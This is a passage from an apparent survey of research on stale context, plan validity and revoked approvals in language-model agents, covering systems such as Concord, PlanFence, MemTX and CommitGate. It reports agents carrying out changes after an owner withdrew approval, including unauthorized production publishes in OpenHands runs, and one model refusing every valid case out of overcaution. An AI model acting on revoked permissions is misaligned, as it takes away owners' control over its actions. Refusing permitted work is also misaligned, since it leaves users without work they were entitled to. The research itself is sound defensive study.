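The first two rows are good evidence that one wrong record can change what an agent does, because everything else stayed the same. Removing the record prevented most of the unsafe actions, but the agent often needed the information to finish the job. StateWise also did better than an agent whose record was correct from the start, so its extra checks must have helped in ways besides repairing that record.

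StateWise's repairs lasted into later tasks. In 32 sequences of four tasks, where only the stored records carried over, it completed every later task correctly in 90.6% of sequences. No sequence succeeded when the wrong record was left in place. On a separate set of 20 cases, the rate of correct outcomes ranged from 80.0% to 94.4% across four models, including Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max.

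The tests introduced one error at a time, simulated the developer's replies, and gave StateWise the commands for checking each kind of record. Some records were wrong in ways other than being stale. The study also examined 100 real coding sessions and found 40 possible cases of an agent relying on information that no longer applied. A language model identified these cases, so 40% is not a reliable failure rate.

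*CLASHarness* (2026) tests models on conflicts between agents that share a computer. Claude Opus 5 passed 25.2% of the tasks, although its average score was 64.2%. These figures cover all kinds of failure, so they don't show how often a stale belief was the cause.

### Checking without a prompt

STALE and the ice game include the new information in the model's input, so they don't test whether the model would look for it. StateWise does check for new information, but the surrounding software controls when. A model that does well with StateWise may never check anything on its own.

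Peng and colleagues came closest to testing this with a simpler method called Live Refresh. They told the agent to inspect the project and update what it knew, but let it choose what to inspect and when. It did so in 105 of the 150 cases. Only 42.0% of the outcomes were correct, and 15.3% of the cases included an unsafe action. StateWise got 88.7% right in the same comparison.

A 42.0% success rate means that 87 cases failed. The agent did not refresh in 45 cases, so it must have refreshed and still failed in at least 42. It may have inspected the wrong thing, or read the right value and kept its old plan. An ordinary agent would get no reminder to refresh and would presumably do so less often.

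## How can an agent's memory and context be kept up to date?

Telling an agent to look for changes, as Peng and colleagues did with Live Refresh, leaves the model to decide what to check. When a file changes, the software around the model can do part of this work by finding the text in the agent's context that came from that file and correcting it. To correct the agent's conclusions as well, the software needs a record of which beliefs the agent based on which others.

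### Recording the reasons for a belief

AI researchers kept such records long before language models existed. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes storing the reasons for each belief, called justifications, so that a program can update its beliefs step by step when someone withdraws a hypothesis. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) describes Doyle's truth maintenance system as a module that maintains the beliefs of a separate problem-solving program.

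Suppose the shop agent stores three beliefs about order 17, which is worth 60:

| Belief | Justification |
|---|---|
| The free-shipping threshold is 100 | the configuration file |
| Order 17 does not ship free | the threshold is 100 and the order is worth 60 |
| The customer owes postage on order 17 | order 17 does not ship free |

When somebody lowers the free-shipping threshold, the agent withdraws its belief that the threshold is 100. The belief that order 17 doesn't ship free has lost its only justification, so the system withdraws it too, and then the belief about postage. The agent then has no belief about the postage. It can conclude that order 17 ships free only after it reads the new threshold of 50 and reasons from it.

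A belief can have more than one justification. If order 17 contains a sofa and the shop never ships furniture free, the order doesn't ship free and the customer still owes postage, whatever the threshold is. The system keeps both conclusions because the furniture rule still justifies them. A simpler system that deleted everything derived from the old threshold would lose two true beliefs.

Justifications can also be circular. An agent might write a summary from a memory note and later rewrite the note from the summary. Each would then justify the other, and both could remain after the original evidence was gone. Doyle's algorithms require beliefs to be well founded, meaning that a belief's support must lead back to something outside the circle.

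*An Assumption-Based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) labels each belief with the sets of assumptions that would support it. "Order 17 does not ship free" would have two such sets, one containing the threshold of 100 and the other the rule about furniture. When an assumption fails, the system ignores every set that contains it, without repeating any reasoning. The drawback is that $n$ assumptions have $2^n$ possible combinations, so 20 assumptions give more than a million.

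In both designs, the problem solver reports each inference to the module that records it. A language model doesn't reliably list what its inferences depend on, so that information has to come from another source. There is little research on this. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works and found that they deal more with storing and retrieving an agent's state than with governing or recovering it.

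### From processor caches to agents

Processors have a related problem. Each core keeps a cache of the memory it uses most, and a cached copy becomes outdated when another core changes the original. The hardware marks the other copies as invalid, and a core fetches the new value only if it needs it, because sending every new value to every core would be slow.

Parakhin (2026), in *Token Coherence*, applies the best-known protocol for this, MESI, to documents that several agents share. The name comes from the four states a copy can be in:

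| State | What it means for an agent's copy |
|---|---|
| Modified | the agent has changed it and not yet published the change |
| Exclusive | no other agent has a valid copy, so this agent may write |
| Shared | it is current, and other agents may also have current copies |
| Invalid | it is outdated, and the agent must fetch the document again before using it |

Suppose agents A and B have both read a planning document, so both copies are in the Shared state. The protocol then works as follows:

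1. A asks a central service for exclusive access. The service marks B's copy Invalid and A's copy Exclusive.
2. A edits its copy, which becomes Modified.
3. A commits the new version, and its copy returns to Shared.
4. B fetches the new version when it next needs the document. If it never does, nobody sends it.

Parakhin recommends a variant that invalidates B's copy only when A commits, so that B doesn't react to an edit that A later abandons. A's exclusive access is a lease that expires after 30 seconds by default. On slow cloud machines, this limit sometimes cancelled valid edits because the model had not finished generating them.

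The protocol is meant to save tokens. If five agents each receive an 8,192-token document at each of 50 steps, they use about two million tokens, mostly on text they already have. In simulations with four agents and three documents, the protocol saved 95% of the tokens when 5% of the agents' actions were writes, and 84% when half of them were. Both figures compare the protocol with sending every document to every agent at every step, so a system that already sends fewer documents would save less. The simulations didn't use a language model, so they don't show whether agents gave better answers.

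Parakhin also reports checking that no agent can use an old copy for more than a fixed number of steps. The published specification doesn't establish this, because it compares a count of steps with a version number and lets an agent read the same copy indefinitely.

A processor can't use a copy that the hardware has marked invalid, but an agent can go on using the text of a document it has already read. That text stays unchanged in the agent's context when the cached copy is marked invalid, and the model can use it without requesting the document again.

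### Concord corrects the context itself

Liu and colleagues, whose shop example appeared earlier, built a system called Concord that uses three steps to correct text already in the context.

The first is registration. When a tool result enters the context, Concord records its source, the source's version and the part the agent read. For a file, these are the path, a hash (a short code computed from the contents) and a range of lines. Concord also records where the text is in the context so that it can find the text later.

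When a source changes, Concord finds the text to invalidate by looking up every piece that came from that source, including text in other agents' contexts. An edit to a file makes text stale only if the edit overlaps the lines the agent read. If an agent has read lines 1 to 20, an edit to line 80 does not make that text stale.

Finally, Concord handles the stale text by a preset rule. It can replace the text with the current version, add a warning, leave the text out of future prompts, or make the agent read the source again. The prototype replaces the text if the edit is small. After a larger edit, it removes the text and tells the agent to reread the file.

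In the shop example, a change from 100 to 50 is small, so Concord would replace the old number in the conversation with the new one, as if the file had always contained 50. The agent would have the right number for its next answer, but no way to determine whether the threshold had changed or its earlier answer had been a mistake. A dated warning would be better for a shop that has to explain the earlier answer to a customer.

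Rewriting old text can also cost more than it appears to. Model providers charge less for the beginning of a prompt when it matches an earlier request, with discounts of 50% to 90%, according to Parakhin. Correcting text near the start of the context removes the discount for everything after it. Liu and colleagues counted tokens, which doesn't account for the lost discount.

### Forty questions and an artificial race

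Liu and colleagues tested Concord on 40 questions from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that each require facts from several documents. They put the documents in a folder and changed a fact in one or more of them, such as a date or a name. After the agent read the false version, the test program restored the true one. An agent passed if its final answer matched the true documents.

The experiment compared Concord with three other methods. The first left the old text alone, the second added an alert that a file had been modified, and the third gave the agent a tool showing the old and new text side by side and rejected any answer until the agent had used it. Further runs without any changes show what the models could do under ideal conditions. Each cell gives the number of correct answers out of 40 and the total tokens used.

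| Method | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes to the files | 40 (285,000) | 40 (220,000) | 40 (411,000) |
| Old text left in place | 20 (590,000) | 15 (409,000) | 24 (563,000) |
| Alert | 26 (610,000) | 23 (431,000) | 31 (621,000) |
| Side-by-side comparison | 36 (1,079,000) | 31 (663,000) | 38 (903,000) |
| Concord | 40 (503,000) | 40 (390,000) | 40 (525,000) |

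The alerts failed mainly because the model didn't act on them. GLM 5.2 reread a file after the alert in 18 of the 40 tasks and got 17 of those right, but it got only 6 of the other 22 right. With Concord, the model usually didn't have to decide whether to reread, because the correct text was already in the prompt.

Concord's perfect score depends on the test program having made its changes through a tool that Concord monitored, which let Concord detect all of them. The result therefore shows that correcting the text is enough once Concord detects a change, but not how often it would detect changes in ordinary use. Every task also included a change that was relevant to the answer, so the test couldn't show the downsides of reacting to irrelevant ones.

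The prototype monitors only one editing tool, apply_patch. If a person changes the configuration file in a text editor, or a script overwrites it, Concord receives no signal and continues to treat the old text as current. The operating system could report changes made by any program, but a remote database may not send such notifications. Concord would then have to check for changes at intervals, and the agent could act on outdated information between checks.

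Concord's overlap test can miss a relevant change even when Concord detects it. Suppose the agent has read the line that sets the threshold to 100, and somebody adds a line further down the file that overrides it. The new line is outside the range the agent read, so Concord leaves the old text in place.

Concord's more serious limitation is that it corrects only what came directly from a tool. If the agent has already written "order 17 does not ship free" in a summary, Concord corrects the threshold but not the summary. The agents in the test had little chance to make this kind of mistake because they usually finished in about four or five steps.

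### Following an old plan with new facts

*Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) addresses part of what Concord leaves out. In its example, a planning agent reads version 3 of a customer's requirements and stores a plan to ship the order. The customer then cancels, which creates version 4. A second agent loads the latest requirements and the latest plan, and ships the order anyway. Both documents are current versions, but the plan was based on requirements that no longer apply.

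In 30 test workflows with no protection, 28 plans were based on the original requirements even though these had since changed. Only 3 of the agents carrying out these plans had an outdated copy of the requirements, and all 3 acted wrongly. The other 25 had the revised version, but 15 of them still followed the old plan and acted wrongly, while 10 acted correctly despite the plan. Chen and colleagues decided how to count these cases after looking at the runs, so the figures are more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a measure of how often it occurs.

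The PlanFence system stores each plan with the exact versions of the records that went into it. The application's code adds these links based on which records it put into the planner's prompt, so the model doesn't have to report what it relied on.

Before an action that the developer has marked as protected, PlanFence compares three versions of every input $x$ that the action depends on. $F(x)$ is the version behind the plan, $C(x)$ is the version that the acting agent has, and $H(x)$ is the current version according to the input's owner, the one agent allowed to change it. The action may go ahead only if

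$$F(x) = C(x) = H(x) \quad \text{for every declared input } x.$$

An ordinary freshness check compares only $C$ with $H$, so it misses the cancelled order:

| Situation | Behind the plan ($F$) | Held by the agent ($C$) | Current ($H$) | PlanFence's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 3 | 3 | 3 | allow the action |
| The agent has loaded the cancellation | 3 | 4 | 4 | ask for a new plan |
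| The agent has not heard of the cancellation | 3 | 3 | 4 | fetch version 4 and ask for a new plan |
| The plan is newer than the agent's copy | 4 | 3 | 4 | fetch version 4 and ask for a new plan |

In the last row the plan is actually fine, but PlanFence asks for a new one as a precaution. The full procedure is:

1. Note which version of each declared input the agent has.
2. Follow the links back from the plan to the inputs. A plan may rest on a review, for example, which in turn rests on the requirements. If a link is missing, or two branches lead to different versions of the same input, block the action.
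3. Ask each owner for the current version.
4. Allow the action if the versions match. If they don't, fetch whatever has changed and ask the agent for a new plan.
5. Check the new plan in the same way, and block the action if it fails as well.

Agents usually can't perform step 2 because the records don't exist. Chen and colleagues showed this with S-Bus, the system that uses an agent's web requests to reconstruct what it has read. When a second agent inherited a plan, S-Bus detected none of 30 conflicts because that agent had never read the old requirements. The same S-Bus checker detected all 30 when it was given the versions of the requirements that the plan was based on. PlanFence detected 29, and its remaining run timed out during startup.

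### How well PlanFence works, and what it costs

In the main live test, teams of five agents handled 30 tasks involving reservations, orders and software deployments. Chen and colleagues changed one requirement after the planning stage. PlanFence and a system that kept the same records in one central store both completed all 30 tasks, while agents with only a freshness check completed none.

That last comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the freshness check fetched the new requirement after the model had chosen its action. In a fairer version, the agent received the new requirement before choosing an action, and it chose the right one in 28 of 30 tasks. It still completed none of them, because an auditor agent working from old information undid the correct action. PlanFence passed the checked requirements on to the auditor. A design that refreshed every agent's information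 before it acted might have done nearly as well, but the experiment didn't include one.

PlanFence has to contact the owners before every protected action. This took between 143 and 237 milliseconds per action over a simulated mobile network, however often the inputs changed. Announcing every change to every agent instead took 52 milliseconds when changes were rare and 1,196 when they were frequent. Announcements were at least as fast up to about one change per action, and PlanFence was faster beyond that. A new plan requires another model call, which took about 0.6 seconds in these tests.

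Frequent changes create a different problem, because PlanFence allows only one new plan. If an input changes at random $\lambda$ times per second on average, and making the plan takes $\delta$ seconds, the chance that nothing changes in the meantime is

$$e^{-\lambda\delta}.$$

With one change per second and a one-second delay, this gives 37%, and PlanFence completed 9 of 30 tasks. With two changes per second and a two-second delay, it gives about 2%, and PlanFence blocked all 30. When the same number of changes affected only an unrelated record, PlanFence completed all 30. The same calculation applies to slower models. If planning takes a minute and an input changes every five minutes on average, about one plan in five will be outdated before it is finished.

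PlanFence also requires replanning after every new version, even if someone has only corrected a spelling mistake. ATR reruns the conditions behind a waiting refund, so it would not block the refund over such a change. But someone has to write those conditions, whereas PlanFence needs only version numbers.

PlanFence's guarantee covers only the inputs that the developer has declared and the application has recorded. If the planner also relied on an unrecorded remark in a chat message, a later correction to that remark won't stop the action. The check and the action also aren't a single atomic step, so an input can change between them. In one of the 252 actions that PlanFence allowed during the tests with continuing changes, an input changed about 9 milliseconds after the owner's reply arrived.

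### MemTX separates writing from believing

Concord and PlanFence both treat the current version of a source as correct. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with memories that may be wrong from the start or that another agent hasn't finished checking. In the paper's example, a customer-service agent looks up order 841, and the tool reports that the customer is entitled to a refund. In most memory systems, any agent could act on that result as soon as it was stored.

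In MemTX, a new note is tentative. The agent writes it as part of a transaction, and other agents normally can't see it until the transaction commits. MemTX applies four checks first:

- The writer must be confident enough, or the source must have high authority.
- The note must be within the period for which it is valid.
- It must not conflict with another note about the same thing. If someone has committed a rival value since the transaction began, MemTX rejects the new note. Otherwise the source with more authority wins, and a tie between different sources goes to the user.
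- It must not depend on a belief that somebody is withdrawing.

MemTX sets aside any note that fails a check. A note that passes becomes committed, and if the transaction is meant to affect the outside world, the note also becomes "action-safe", the system's highest grade.

Agents can read at five isolation levels, which differ in how settled a note must be before an agent can see it. At the lowest level an agent sees everything, and at the highest it sees only action-safe notes. In a scripted test without a language model, the success rate was 69% at the lowest level and 80% at each of the other four, so having more than two levels showed no benefit in that test.

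A separate gate controls actions that nobody can undo, such as refunds and emails. It blocks them while any tentative note outside the transaction's starting snapshot is pending, even one the agent wrote itself. For the riskiest transactions, the memory must also contain at least one action-safe note. Neither condition depends on which beliefs the action relies on. A tentative note about a hotel booking can therefore block the refund for order 841. An action-safe note about the hotel can also satisfy the requirement for that refund, a weakness Li and colleagues confirmed in a scripted test.

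### Repair after a belief is withdrawn

If the refund note turns out to be wrong, an agent can revoke it. MemTX then follows the recorded links to everything derived from the note, revoking beliefs and setting summaries aside for rebuilding. It logs that someone needs to compensate for any reversible action, and records that damage has occurred if an action can't be reversed, such as a refund already paid.

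Unlike truth maintenance, MemTX revokes a derived belief even if it had a second, independent justification. In the sofa example, the agent would lose its belief about postage and have to work it out again. Revoking too much is safer than revoking too little before a refund, but it could cause a lot of repeated work in a large memory.

Li and colleagues name two events that start a repair: an aborted transaction and an explicit revocation. Replacing an old value with a newer one does not start a repair. If the shop's threshold changes from 100 to 50 and an agent only commits the new number, the conclusions drawn from 100 stay active until someone revokes the old note. The repair is therefore better suited to discovered errors than to ordinary changes in the world.

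The tests of MemTX used 90 cases, of which 60 contained a trap and 30 were legitimate tasks that an overcautious system might block. A harder set of 56 cases combined several problems. The table compares MemTX with the best of eight other methods for each model.

| Model | MemTX, main set | Best other method | MemTX, harder set | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 82.2% | 87.5% | 67.9% |
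| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1% | 67.8% | 51.8% | 44.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4% | 83.3% | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2% | 81.1% | 91.1% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 77.8% | 92.9% | 76.8% |

In another 24 refund cases, MemTX never led to a wrong refund with any of the models, while the other methods led to wrong refunds in 12.5% to 50% of cases. MemTX was about as fast as the other methods and used up to 14% more tokens.

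Li and colleagues wrote the test cases around the failures that MemTX addresses, and built most of the competing systems themselves from published descriptions. They designed each group of cases in the harder set to make one part of MemTX essential, so it is unsurprising that systems without that part did badly. The scores are good evidence that the parts work as intended, but not of how often agents run into these problems or how MemTX would do on cases written by somebody else.

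The two kinds of failure that remained are the most useful results. In one, an agent copied private information into a shared summary without declaring its source. MemTX blocks such a summary if the agent names the private source, but without that declaration it could not trace the summary back to it. Every method failed in all of these cases with every model.

In the second, MemTX correctly rejected an outdated note, and the agent submitted the same note again in a new transaction. That transaction began after the rival value was committed, so the note no longer counted as late, and MemTX could accept it if it had enough authority. A database avoids this by rerunning the whole transaction, including its reads, but an agent can retry only the write unless the software makes it read again first.

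### When each system checks

The three systems act at different moments, and each depends on a different kind of record.

| | Concord | PlanFence | MemTX |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it checks | when a watched source changes | just before a protected action | when a note commits, and before an irreversible action |
| Record it needs | the source of each observation | the inputs behind each plan | the parents of each note |
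| Who supplies the record | software that watches tool calls | the application's code | the agent |
| Measured cost | 5% to 15% fewer tokens than leaving stale text in place | 0.14 to 0.24 seconds per action, plus a model call for a new plan | up to 14% more tokens |
| What it misses | unwatched changes, and conclusions already drawn | undeclared inputs, and changes after the check | undeclared parents, and changes nobody writes to memory |

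These costs come from different tests, so the figures can't be used to rank the systems. Concord's saving, for example, comes from tasks in which agents with stale text wasted effort.

Of the differences in the table, who supplies the record probably matters most for reliability. Software can log a tool call or the contents of a prompt automatically. MemTX relies on the agent to name its sources, and its worst failures occurred when an agent didn't. But automatic records are less precise, because they show what the model received, not what it used. A system that treats everything in the prompt as a premise will trigger unnecessary replanning.

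Timing also matters, as the canary run shows. Suppose each system could read the cluster. PlanFence would have let agent B create geo-canary because every version was still current then. After agent A's repair, Concord could have corrected B's context but not the canary. MemTX could have traced the canary to B's belief about geo if B had recorded the link and someone had revoked the belief. Even then, it would only have logged that the canary needed fixing, and an agent or a person would still have had to change the image.

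## Is a permission still valid when the action takes effect?

PlanFence leaves a brief gap between its check and the action, in which an input can still change and make the result of the check wrong. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race, and MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses lists it as *CWE-367*. The DynamoDB outage began with a race of this kind.

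If a program can't check and act in one atomic step, MITRE recommends shortening the gap between the two, but warns that this "will not fix the problem". Agents lengthen the gap because a language model runs between the check and the action. If the agent also waits for a person's approval, the gap can last for hours.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source browser agents. In one test, the agent has to buy a ticket if it costs at most $600. The page shows $500, then refreshes to $700 while the model is still choosing its next step. All ten agents failed on at least one of the three kinds of page change tested. The paper's remedy is to monitor the page while the model thinks and cancel the action if something relevant changes. This shortens the gap between the last check and the action from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. It can't eliminate the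 gap, because browsers don't let outside programs freeze a page.

### The first study of language-model agents

In August 2025, Lilienthal and Hong published *Mind the Gap*, the first study of TOCTOU in language-model agents. They started from AgentDojo, a collection of 97 tasks in simulated bank, Slack, travel and office accounts, and kept the 66 that suited their question and needed at least two tool calls. They reviewed the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand and judged that 56 contained a possible race, because a later call relied on something an earlier call had read.

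They tried three countermeasures:

- Prompt rewriting has a model reword the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
- State integrity monitoring has GPT-4o label the pairs of tools that could form a race, and stops an agent that is about to complete such a pair. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions, and 14% of those the agent planned itself.
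- Tool fusing joins two calls into one, so that the model doesn't run between them. In the Slack tasks, the average gap fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of executed trajectories (complete runs of a task) that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight to about five, which could be chance. The 12% probably includes only what the monitor detected, since the researchers had manually found a possible race in 55 of the 66 plans. They counted opportunities for a race, not successful attacks.

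Tool fusing had the clearest effect, but it left a gap of 0.07 seconds between the two fused calls, during which another process can change the resource unless the service locks it. There is also little research on the problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers on the security of what agents execute and put only two in the category for TOCTOU.

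### Seventeen approvals that did not cover the action

When an agent carries out an approved action, the approval must still be in force and must cover what the agent is about to do, even if the resource is unchanged. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories in which an agent product failed to meet these requirements. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, and the others concern Cursor and Claude Code. The vendors have fixed all of the reported flaws.

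In five of the advisories, somebody had approved a script, a command, a working directory, a configuration entry or a queued action. The product still acted on that approval after the script, the configuration, the meaning of a name or the policy had changed.

In the other twelve, nothing changed between the approval and the action, but the product did something the approval didn't cover. For example, it ran a command with details the approval screen had left out, or ran an approved command in a different folder or on a different machine. Checking for changes would not have caught these errors.

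The collection can't show how common such failures are, because it comes mostly from one product and includes only problems that somebody reported and fixed. A broader audit, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), tested whether agent frameworks tie an approval to its exact effect. Of the eight frameworks where this could be measured, three passed, one passed in part and four failed. These results describe the frameworks' default behaviour, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps.

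### Five kinds of evidence

Santos-Grueiro proposes a rule called commit-time authorization. When a change commits, the service that carries it out must have one complete and current justification for exactly that change. A justification can contain five kinds of evidence. The last column applies each kind to the hypothetical agent that deleted an old orders table after the owner withdrew approval.

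| Evidence | What it has to establish | For the orders table |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | a permission for this exact change is still in force | the owner has not withdrawn the approval |
| Premise | the facts behind the permission are still true | the table is still at the version the owner approved for deletion |
| Dependency | everything that had to happen first has happened | the agent has finished copying the columns for the report |
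| Binding | the request matches what the grant allows | the request deletes this table and no other |
| Eligibility | the agent may still act by this route | nobody has cancelled the clean-up job |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding. The person writing the policy for a type of action decides which of the other three to require. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) illustrates why premises matter with a case where somebody approves the payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor. Nobody has revoked the approval, but it should no longer authorize the payment.

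Let $\sigma$ be the current state, $c$ the exact change and $J$ a justification made up of a grant $g_J$, premises $P_J$, dependencies $O_J$, a binding $b_J$ and eligibility $e_J$. The core of the definition is

$$\begin{aligned} Valid(\sigma,c,J) \iff{}& Coherent(J) \land Live_\sigma(g_J,c) \land Current_\sigma(P_J) \\ &\land Ready_\sigma(O_J) \land Bound(b_J,c) \land Eligible_\sigma(e_J). \end{aligned}$$

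Two further conditions require that no piece of evidence is missing and that each comes from a source the policy trusts for it. $Coherent(J)$ means that every piece was issued for the same justification $J$. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of justifications that accompany the request, the change may commit only if

$$\exists J \in \mathcal{C}\;\; Valid(\sigma,c,J).$$

An action is still permitted if at least one valid justification for it remains. For example, if two managers have each approved a change and either approval is sufficient, the agent can still make the change after one manager withdraws approval.

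Santos-Grueiro built CommitGate, a program that applies this rule. It collects signed evidence from the services that own each fact and looks for a complete justification. This first check is provisional, because somebody could revoke the approval before the write. The service that makes the change therefore has to check again in the same atomic step as the write.

### Approvals 3 and 4

The coherence condition looks like a formality, but without it a service can accept a change that nobody has approved. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent wants to change the status of a support ticket:

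1. The ticket is at version 7, and somebody gives approval 3 for the change.
2. The ticket moves to version 8, and somebody gives approval 4 for the change at that version.
3. Somebody revokes approval 4. Approval 3 is still in force.

| | Is the approval in force? | Is the ticket still at the version it was given for? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | yes | no, it was given for version 7 |
| Approval 4 | no | yes, it was given for version 8 |

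A service that checks each requirement separately finds that approval 3 is in force and that the evidence that came with approval 4 matches the ticket's current version. Both are genuine and current, so both checks pass. But the only person who approved the change at version 8 has withdrawn that approval.

The error lies in the order of two quantifiers. If $k$ stands for a kind of evidence, the separate checks establish only that

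$$\forall k\;\exists J\;\; J \text{ satisfies } k, \qquad\text{while the rule requires}\qquad \exists J\;\forall k\;\; J \text{ satisfies } k.$$

CommitGate enforces the second condition by having each service sign its evidence together with the identifier of one justification. The mixture of approvals 3 and 4 fails because its parts have different identifiers. If nobody had revoked approval 4, CommitGate would still have rejected the mixture, but it would have accepted approval 4's own justification, and the change would have gone ahead.

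None of the 17 advisories involved this error. Santos-Grueiro produced it only in constructed cases, including one with LangChain, a widely used agent framework. The change went through when the identifier check was removed.

### Why an unchanged version number does not prove permission

An owner can withdraw an approval without changing the object, so a write that checks the object's version still goes through. Santos-Grueiro tested this with one service that held approvals and another that held tickets. Five models prepared the requests, and the ticket stayed at version 7 throughout. All 15 runs in each cell of the table ended the same way.

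| What happened to the approval | Check the ticket's version | Recheck both services, then write | Single-use reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | authorized change | authorized change | authorized change |
| Withdrawn before the recheck | unauthorized change | refused | refused |
| Withdrawn after the recheck | unauthorized change | unauthorized change | refused |
| Replaced by another valid approval | authorized change | authorized change | authorized change |

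Rechecking both services still leaves a gap between the recheck and the write. The last row matters because a service could prevent every unauthorized change by refusing all changes.

A permission can also lapse without anybody withdrawing it. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) describes a team that has spent 9 credits of a daily limit of 10. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, one from Alice's account and the other from Bob's. Either transfer is allowed on its own, but together they would bring the team's spending to 11. Once one transfer goes through, the other is no longer allowed, but comparing the accounts' versions reveals no conflict because the transfers change different accounts.

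MasuGate treats the budget as part of what each transfer reads and writes. In a heavier test with 256 attempted transfers, MasuGate allowed 50, as did every other correct method. Checking the budget and then paying, without coordination, allowed about 79. If a transfer has to wait for a person's approval, MasuGate can either reserve the money during the wait or check the policy again afterwards. If it checks again, it may refuse a transfer the person has just approved.

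### A reservation that works once

When one service holds both the approval and the resource, it can check both in the transaction that makes the change. When they belong to separate services, the ticket service can't stop the approval service from revoking an approval while it writes. Santos-Grueiro bridges the two with a reservation:

1. The agent requests a change, and CommitGate finds a complete justification for it.
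2. The approval service checks that the approval is still in force and issues a reservation. The reservation specifies the exact change, the ticket's version, an expiry time and a number that nobody has used before.
3. The ticket service checks these details, marks the number as used and makes the change, all in one atomic step.

Once the approval service has issued a reservation, revoking the approval no longer stops the change. In one test, the service issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock, to expire at tick 12. Somebody revoked the approval at tick 11, but the reservation still worked at tick 12. It didn't work at tick 13. If the reservation lasts for a time $\tau$ and each service's clock is within $\epsilon$ of a common time, the ticket service can use it at most

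$$\tau + 2\epsilon$$

after the approval service issued it. Permission was therefore valid recently, but not necessarily at the moment of the change. If the owner needs revocation to take effect immediately, the two services have to coordinate every commit or be able to cancel reservations. Two-phase locking has the opposite drawback, because it makes the owner wait until the agent has finished.

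A reservation can be short because the approval service issues it after the model has chosen its action, so it has to last only as long as the software needs to deliver it. But when one program on a desktop computer handled sixteen workers at once, the median delay was 342 milliseconds, and almost no reservation with a limit of 100 milliseconds was used in time. With a separate program for each worker, the delay fell to about 21 milliseconds, and on cloud machines over 95% of the changes to separate tickets went through within the 100-millisecond limit.

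When sixteen workers asked to change the same ticket, only one succeeded, no matter how long their reservations lasted. The first change raised the ticket's version, so the other fifteen reservations referred to a version that no longer existed.

On average, CommitGate took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer to check a request than a simpler program that used the same evidence. That is a small part of the complete path, which took 47 to 57 milliseconds, including the reservation and the write. Both programs used reservations, so the comparison doesn't measure how much delay reservations add.

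### How models respond when an approval disappears

Santos-Grueiro also measured what agents do without any protection. The agents worked on 18 tasks with local services and were told to make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. After the agent had begun, an owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact the approval depended on. The agent then got no signal, got a notice, or could look up the current status with a tool. The table shows how many runs completed the task through an unauthorized change.

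| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

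The figures in the first column partly reflect the study's design, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent had no tool that could reveal the change and so could not complete the task without breaking the rule. In the other 14, an ordinary read would have revealed the change, yet each of the four models with complete results still made an unauthorized change in 8 to 13 of those runs. Anthropic's interface refused many of Fable 5's requests on security grounds, so its figures come from a selected set of runs.

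Notices worked well for the three strongest models. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures happened because it sent the change together with an earlier request, before a notice could reach it. Every notice has this limit, because an agent can't act on one that arrives after the change.

The status tool helps show whether models check for changes without a reminder. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always used it and then usually stopped the action. It did much worse with Live Refresh, where it had to decide which of a project's facts to inspect. A single tool with an obvious purpose seems easier to use well, although the tasks also differed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 obeyed every notice but looked for a change in only a third of its runs.

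A model can also be too cautious. In a simpler test, an explicit flag marked when a required fact was no longer valid. GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in only 4 of 215 flagged cases, but it also refused all 54 cases in which nothing was wrong, because it would not proceed without checking again and the test didn't allow that.

Ordinary success scores can hide the problem. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a public benchmark, and withdrew the approval just before the change. Four of the five models still completed all three tasks, and they received full marks because the official scorer compares only the final database with the expected one.

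### OpenHands and LangChain

In a more realistic test, coding agents fixed old bugs in Requests, a popular Python library, and then published the result. They ran on OpenHands, an open-source system for coding agents. After the agent read the approval to publish to production, the owner revoked it. With a check on only the code repository, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 published to production without permission in all 12 runs, although their code passed every test.

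When the publishing service also checked the approval, it refused all of these attempts. In 11 of 12 runs, the agent then published to staging, for which it had a separate approval. In the remaining run, it stopped. The instructions had named staging as the fallback, so the agents didn't have to think of it. No agent had looked up the approval's status before first trying to publish. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so their runs provide little evidence.

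LangChain lets a developer pause an agent until a person approves its next tool call. After the approval arrives, LangChain runs the call without reading the state again. In 23 runs, Santos-Grueiro changed a ticket or its approval during the pause, and LangChain carried out 28 changes that no valid approval covered. With an added check before the call and another in the ticket service, the software refused all 28. A better model could not have prevented LangChain's changes, because the model doesn't run between the approval and the call.

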